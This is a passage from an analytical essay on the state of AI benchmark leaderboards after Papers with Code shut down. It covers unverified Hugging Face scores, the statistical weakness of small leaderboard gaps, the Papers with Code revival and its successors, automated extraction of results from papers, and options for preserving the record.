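InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026) described submissions under the new system as "transparent, versioned, and reproducible". The Hub keeps versions, but that alone doesn't show that a score is reproducible. A "verified" badge requires cryptographic proof that the test ran on Hugging Face's own computing service with the testing program Inspect.

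In October 2026 VIDRAFT, the organization behind a model named FINAL-Bench, looked up all 1,108 results on the 44 official leaderboards that had any and found none marked verified. It published the audit on the developer site DEV, and Blanco summarized it in Spanish. VIDRAFT has a stake because its model leads 11 of the 44 leaderboards, but its count of unverified results includes those 11 first places, and anyone can repeat the count through Hugging Face's public interface without logging in.

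An unverified score can still be correct. Papers with Code never reran models either, but its scores usually linked to a paper that described the experiment. On the Hub, 16 of the 33 first-place scores held by organizations other than VIDRAFT had no notes on how they were measured.

Some of VIDRAFT's own leads also show how little a first place can mean:

| Leaderboard | Subject | FINAL-Bench | Best rival | Gap |
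|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 88.12 | 88.00 | 0.12 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 94.44 | 93.50 | 0.94 |
| AIME 2026 | Mathematics contest | 100 | 97.70 | 2.30 |
| LEXam-hard | Law exams | 45.72 | 40.82 | 4.90 |

MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions. If we treat them as a random sample of possible questions, the standard error of a score near 88% is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.88 \times 0.12}{12{,}032}} \approx 0.0030,$$

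or 0.30 percentage points. For the difference between two independent scores, it is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.42 points. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is therefore roughly 0.12 ± 0.82, which includes zero. Both models answered the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison would probably give a narrower interval, but the leaderboard has only the totals.

The AIME score depends on how answers are counted. FINAL-Bench answered each question 16 times, and only its most common answer counted. Its average accuracy over single answers was 98.75%, so if the rival's 97.70% is also an average, the gap on the same measure is about one percentage point.

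Cost may explain the missing badges. *Evaluating agents on the Hub* (Rogge, 2026) describes current benchmarks in which each task contains a whole software project and may take a model hundreds of steps. Running such a benchmark usually requires a workstation, several paid accounts and a laptop left running for a day. In November, Rogge tested six open models on a Google engineering benchmark using only Hugging Face's machines. This could make checking easier, but someone still has to pay for the computing, while copying a number from a paper is almost free.

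### The 2026 revival

Niels Rogge's site, paperswithcode.co, has restored more of the original than anything else from Hugging Face. It opened in mid-May 2026 with tasks, methods and leaderboards. In June, Rogge wrote in *Reviving Papers with Code* that AI agents read the papers and build the tables, and that he verified the results himself "for now".

He had begun with influential papers that he knew held records, including those on the Qwen language models and RF-DETR, an object detection model. This shortcut is sensible for a table of current leaders but less useful for history, because a progress curve also needs the models that held the record years ago. It also depends on how well one person knows each field.

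A week after the launch, Rogge counted about 3,000 results on the new site and was working through the models supported by Transformers, Hugging Face's software library. He can't have imported all of the old record by then, since the old site had almost four times as many leaderboards as the new one had results. He may have added older tables since.

The new site fixes some of the original's weaknesses. One leaderboard can show several metrics, so readers can compare object detection models on speed as well as accuracy. Users can submit blog posts, GitHub projects and papers from outside arXiv, and AI adds the task, code and results. DeepSeek-V4, for example, has an entry although its makers didn't post it on arXiv. One commenter in *Reviving Papers with Code* submitted a medical preprint and found it "super straightforward". Another was disappointed that the site covers only AI, since few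 of the papers relevant to their work would fit.

By August the site's search covered more than 110,000 papers, according to PyTorchKR's *Hugging Face가 Papers with Code 논문 11만 편의 하이브리드 검색을 만든 방법* (2026). That is about a fifth of the number in the old archive, and many of the searchable papers may have no leaderboard results.

The search combines two rankings, one by matching words and one by similarity of meaning, so it can find a paper that never uses the searcher's terms. It merges them by a method called reciprocal rank fusion, which in its usual form gives paper $d$ the score

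$$\sum_i \frac{1}{k + r_i(d)},$$

where $r_i(d)$ is the paper's position in ranking $i$ and $k$ is a constant, often 60. A paper in third place on both lists gets 2/63, or 0.032, and beats a paper that comes first on one list and is missing from the other, which gets 0.016. Software can search the site too, through a command-line tool that Rogge (2026) presented in *How Hugging Face Inference Endpoints, Jobs, and Buckets Power Search on Papers with Code*.

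Checking results is the likely bottleneck. At one minute per result, checking 3,000 results takes 50 hours. If a tenth of the 110,000 papers had four results each, checking them would take one person about 18 working weeks, and new papers would keep arriving. The site will either stay selective, recruit more checkers, or publish unchecked results.

The revival also doesn't have the old site's address, paperswithcode.com, which still redirected to Trending Papers in June 2026. Years of links in papers and course notes therefore lead to a page without leaderboards, while the new leaderboards are at an address that differs by one letter. Hugging Face runs both pages and could at least link prominently from one to the other.

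### Independent successors

Several independent projects started from the old data. OpenCodePapers put the tables back online, but with gaps, as its ImageNet page shows. Others have tried to improve on the original, though most information about them comes from their own descriptions.

CodeSOTA claims to track more than 286 benchmarks and 143 models in 17 research areas, and to verify results independently "where possible". *The Data Flywheel* counts the old site's benchmarks as CodeSOTA's starting data, but CodeSOTA actively tracks only about 3% of them. It promises publication, verification and model-version dates for every score, though the year on its CoCa entry suggests that readers should still check them. *Papers with Code shut down in July 2025* acknowledges that there is "no single drop-in replacement", including CodeSOTA itself.

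Wizwand tries to make results from different papers comparable. Its first version used data from Papers with Code, but papers often use different names for the same dataset, or the same name for different tests. Since February 2026, Wizwand has used a language model to determine which results belong together, according to Coursera.

One Wizwand page, on turning images into video, covers even small benchmarks with only four or six entries, some of them updated within the past week. It also lists a model called DDRL as the state of the art on two benchmarks with a score of 0% for "Delta Vote". This is probably because the paper used DDRL as the reference point for other models and the software recorded it as a result.

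HyperAI looks much larger, with more than 73,000 benchmarks and 18,000 papers. Coursera calls this comparable to Papers with Code, but it uses the old site's size in 2019, about 18,000 papers. HyperAI also lists about four benchmarks per paper, which suggests that it counts something smaller than a leaderboard, perhaps individual results.

### What automatic extraction can do now

Nearly all these projects need software to do what volunteers used to do. The best-documented test is in graph learning, a specialty that deals with networks such as molecules or links between web pages. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) collected 27,723 results on 111 datasets from 885 peer-reviewed papers by 15 October 2026. That is about nine times as many results as the Papers with Code revival had for all of AI in its first week.

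Like AxCell, the older extraction program, the software works from a paper's LaTeX source. A language model first checks the title and abstract for relevance. It then identifies the datasets the paper used, finds the tables with results for them, and extracts the numbers one dataset at a time. Having a model do everything in one step was less reliable. The main model is small enough to run on two graphics cards, and reprocessing the whole collection takes about three days.

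Ritzert gave six language models the same published table of 26 results and compared their output with a human's. Every number they extracted was correct. Three models found all 26 rows, while the other three skipped the same nine, apparently because they mistook versions of a method for side experiments. The test covered only one table, but it suggests that the difficulty has moved from reading numbers to deciding which ones to include. AxCell made far more errors in 2020, though on a much broader test.

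The software can't yet read PDFs, so it misses papers that aren't on arXiv. Only about 80% of papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2022–2024 were there. The software can also merge results that researchers obtained under different rules. Ritzert has added safeguards against this but notes that even people find it hard to tell whether two results are comparable.

The collection also shows that, without a shared record to consult, researchers can report worse scores for a method than those already published. In 67.1% of the papers Ritzert analyzed, at least one method had a significantly better score in another, already published paper. Comparing a new method with a poor score for an older one makes the new method look stronger than it is.

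To measure how much this matters, Ritzert calculated how far the better score would move the older method toward the record:

$$\frac{|\text{score in this paper} - \text{best published score for the method}|}{|\text{score in this paper} - \text{best score by any method}|}$$

Suppose a paper reports a score of 80% for an older method, another paper had already got 86% with the same method, and the record is 90%. The higher score closes 60% of the gap between the reported score and the record. In 38.5% of cases, the higher score closed at least half of the gap.

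The 67.1% is probably too high. Any difference counted as significant when neither paper gave a standard deviation. Each comparison also used the best of all earlier scores, which is partly luck, and a paper with many comparisons has more chances to fail one. Even so, the problem looks real, and it was less common on a group of datasets with a long-running, hand-maintained leaderboard. That leaderboard may have helped authors find the right score, though those datasets also have stricter testing rules.

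### What forecasters use now

Forecasters who follow the leading general models have good substitutes. Epoch AI, a research group, maintains a database of benchmark results and combines many of them into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In outline, the index treats model $m$'s score on benchmark $b$ as

$$s_{mb} \approx \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big),$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, $\alpha_b$ is how sharply scores rise with capability, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. When models reach the top of one benchmark, harder ones can continue the same scale. Papers with Code had nothing like this, and each of its curves ended when its benchmark became too easy. One drawback is that new scores can change the estimates for older models, so a forecasting question has to specify which version of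 the index will settle it.

This method works only if the same models take many of the same tests. A network trained to predict the properties of molecules may have a score on only one dataset, so it can't be placed on the common scale. The Hub's 44 active leaderboards don't fill the gap either. Papers with Code was often the only place that listed results for these specialized tasks side by side, so its closure probably did far more damage to them than to forecasts about general models.

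This should not be overstated. General models now do many jobs that used to need specialized ones, so some old leaderboards would matter less today anyway. Some benchmarks were also poor measures to begin with. Ritzert found that in 57.3% of papers with results on Cornell, a small dataset of linked web pages, no graph method matched the best known score of a plain neural network that ignores the links. A forecaster would learn little about progress in graph learning from a live Cornell leaderboard. But showing that took a large collection of results, which most specialties don't have.

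### Who should keep the record?

The case for public ownership starts from López-Moreno and colleagues' warning about corporate sponsors: one company could end Papers with Code on its own, and the revival depends on another company. TIB, the German library that runs the Open Research Knowledge Graph, has no models of its own to rank, and preserving research is part of its job.

Journals and conferences have a different advantage because authors want to publish in them. A conference could require each submission to include a short form with the task, dataset, metric and score. NeurIPS did something similar for code in 2020. Authors know which of their numbers is the main result, so nobody would need software to identify it. But the claims would still be unverified, and the forms would miss models announced elsewhere, such as DeepSeek-V4.

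Defenders of the commercial route can point out that the open license let volunteers copy nearly everything, and that new sites were soon running on the data. A public owner doesn't guarantee an up-to-date record either. The portion of the old leaderboards held by the Open Research Knowledge Graph seems to date from 2021, and the graph also needs people to enter and check results.

The rescue depended on somebody downloading the files from Meta's servers before they disappeared, so the most useful safeguard may be a recent copy held by someone other than the site's operator. A library could collect the full data every month and keep each version, while a company or a group of volunteers ran the site. Forecasters could then look up what a leaderboard showed on a given day, which they can't do with the old archive. A common format would make such copies easier to combine, and since February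 2026 the EvalEval Coalition, a group from several institutions, has been working on the reporting of results through a project called Every Eval Ever. Rogge mentioned in *Reviving Papers with Code* that the revival backs up its data in Hugging Face's own storage. This protects the revival against a technical failure, but not against Hugging Face deciding to close it.
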